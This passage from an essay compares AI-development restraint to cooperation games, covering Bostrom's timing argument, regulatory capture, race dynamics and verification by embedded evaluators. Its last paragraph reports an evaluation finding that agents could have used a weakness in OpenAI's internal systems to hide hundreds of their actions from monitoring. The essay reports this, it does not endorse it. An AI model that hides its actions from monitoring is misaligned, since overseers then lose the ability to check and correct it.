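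*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only people who are already alive. They will all die without a great medical advance, so Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal condition. In a hypothetical case, someone who expects to live another 40 years without superintelligence, and another 400 if it went well, would have the same life expectancy either way if developing it carried a 90% risk of death. Bostrom concludes that, under many assumptions, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

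Restraint for a year or two can be worthwhile even on this narrower view. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If safe AI would have saved all of those people, a year's delay benefits the living overall when it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Amodei expects the first year or two to reduce the risk greatly, which would easily exceed that threshold. A tenth or twentieth year might not reduce it enough unless safety research kept making progress. Disagreement about short pauses is therefore more about how much safety researchers can achieve in that time than about the value of future generations.

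Bostrom's 2013 argument also concerns extinction, which the experiments leave out. In the intergenerational goods game, the continuation probability is fixed, and later players still exist even if they find the pool empty. After an extinction there would be no later players, so restraint in AI development would raise the continuation probability itself. If it rose from 0.8 to 0.9, the expected number of later generations would go from four to nine. This would matter immensely to Bostrom, but players in the experiments responded little to the number of people who would come after them.

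### Those who see no need to slow down

Some people reject the comparison because they do not believe that there is a disaster to avert, or that a slowdown would prevent it. UA.News reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagrees with Amodei and Altman that the industry needs to slow down, and notes that Nvidia earns its money from building AI infrastructure. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie has no such obvious interest. In an interview for *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026), he called the belief that people can control the speed of development a delusion, and doubted that controlling it would have much virtue. If the danger is small, the companies are in the first case of the example with two rivals, where restraint only delays the benefits.

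Amodei rejects stopping AI development entirely as "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that careful developers can make the risks very small, and he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Others suspect that restraint serves the companies that call for it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules to keep out competitors. The Semafor editor Reed Albergotti argues that a slowdown would help the leading laboratories financially, since each new model costs far more than the last. Agreeing with rivals to slow down might also count as collusion, according to UA.News. Amodei has asked the American government to consider waivers from competition law.

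Restraint by companies differs seriously from cooperation in the games. When players in a public goods game cooperate, the whole group benefits and nobody outside it loses. When companies agree to sell less or to develop products more slowly, they may raise their own profits at their customers' expense. A joint slowdown can both protect the public and enrich the companies, so rivals' agreement to one is not evidence that it serves the public interest. The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks the charge of regulatory capture is weak here, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of view, while the public is watching the AI debate closely and with suspicion.

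### No test with AI developers as players

The experiments on delay and later generations described so far did not have players act as rival AI developers, and they do not show how people behave when holding back also helps a competitor. Møller and colleagues used AI only to give players advice.

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models such a race, in which several teams each want to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. More surprisingly, the teams also take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. In its November essay, OpenAI promised to publish its progress in perplexity despite the competitive sensitivity, and in this model that could increase the danger. Information about whether rivals are keeping their promises is different,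 because conditional cooperators need it.

A test would not be difficult to design. Players could represent companies that choose in each round between advancing and securing their product, with a bonus for whoever is ahead. The researchers could then vary two things separately, as Jacquet and colleagues did not:

| | The players lose their earnings | Later strangers lose theirs |
|---|---|---|
| The loss comes the same day | A near danger to the developers | A near danger to other people |
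| The loss comes months later | A distant danger to the developers | A distant danger to other people |

A further condition without the bonus would show how much of any failure is due to rivalry. Even this experiment would measure the choices of students or online workers, not those of company boards.

### What the experiments suggest for an agreement

The strongest finding from the experiments is that a rule must bind everyone whose choices matter. In the partial vote, the rule did not bind two players, and that was enough for most pools to be lost eventually. Amodei wants his proposals to become law because voluntary steps by a few companies are not enough. An American law could bind companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but not a Chinese company. Amodei wants coordination with China too, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports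 his condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He would also restrict China's access to advanced chips.

Lifland argues that restraint within the United States will probably not be enough, because the country's lead over China is much shorter than the many years he thinks are needed. His plan is a form of conditional cooperation in which the United States cooperates first, before China has agreed to do the same. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

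The experiments give limited support to a law that covers only some developers. A vote that bound only three of the five players saved far more pools than no vote, at least for a while, and for AI the delay may matter most if researchers use it well. But the two unbound players gained nothing extra when the other three held back. An unbound AI company could gain customers, staff and a lead, so a partial rule may work worse for AI than it did in the laboratory.

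The experiments also support a second idea, bringing some of the payoff forward. The evidence for it is weaker, since intermediate targets in the climate games led to earlier payments without clearly making success more common. For AI, the earlier payoffs could include contracts reserved for companies that pass an audit, or a good reputation among recruits. Penalties for missing a safety deadline would work the same way. Amodei puts the danger within a year, so people who share his view need such incentives more to make up for the customers a cautious company loses than to overcome impatience. Those who expect the danger in 25 years need them for both reasons.

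The remaining lesson concerns confidence that others will comply. In the climate game, players see all payments after each round. But Tech Trenches points out that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's delay to pretraining, because they never saw the original date and will not see when it starts. The newsletter does believe there was some delay, because the company had mentioned one in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It is harsher about Anthropic's earlier pledge to slow down only if every rival did so, arguing that one of them never will.

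Embedded evaluators are meant to close this gap. They are outside experts with roughly the same access as employees, who can check whether a company follows the practices it claims. Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Altman had already told his staff that he was open to a joint voluntary pause, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thinks rivals may find it hard to agree. This looks like the early rounds of a successful climate group, in which a small visible payment encourages the next player. But a desk and an access badge for an evaluator cost a company little, and supportive statements are easy to make. Cooperation in the tree groups also started well and then collapsed.

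Outside checks can also reveal safety problems. In October the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had fixed all the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times. In a game where each company holds back only as long as it trusts the others, such a discovery could end the cooperation. It could also give rivals more reason to believe the company's next report, if the company visibly repairs the fault.
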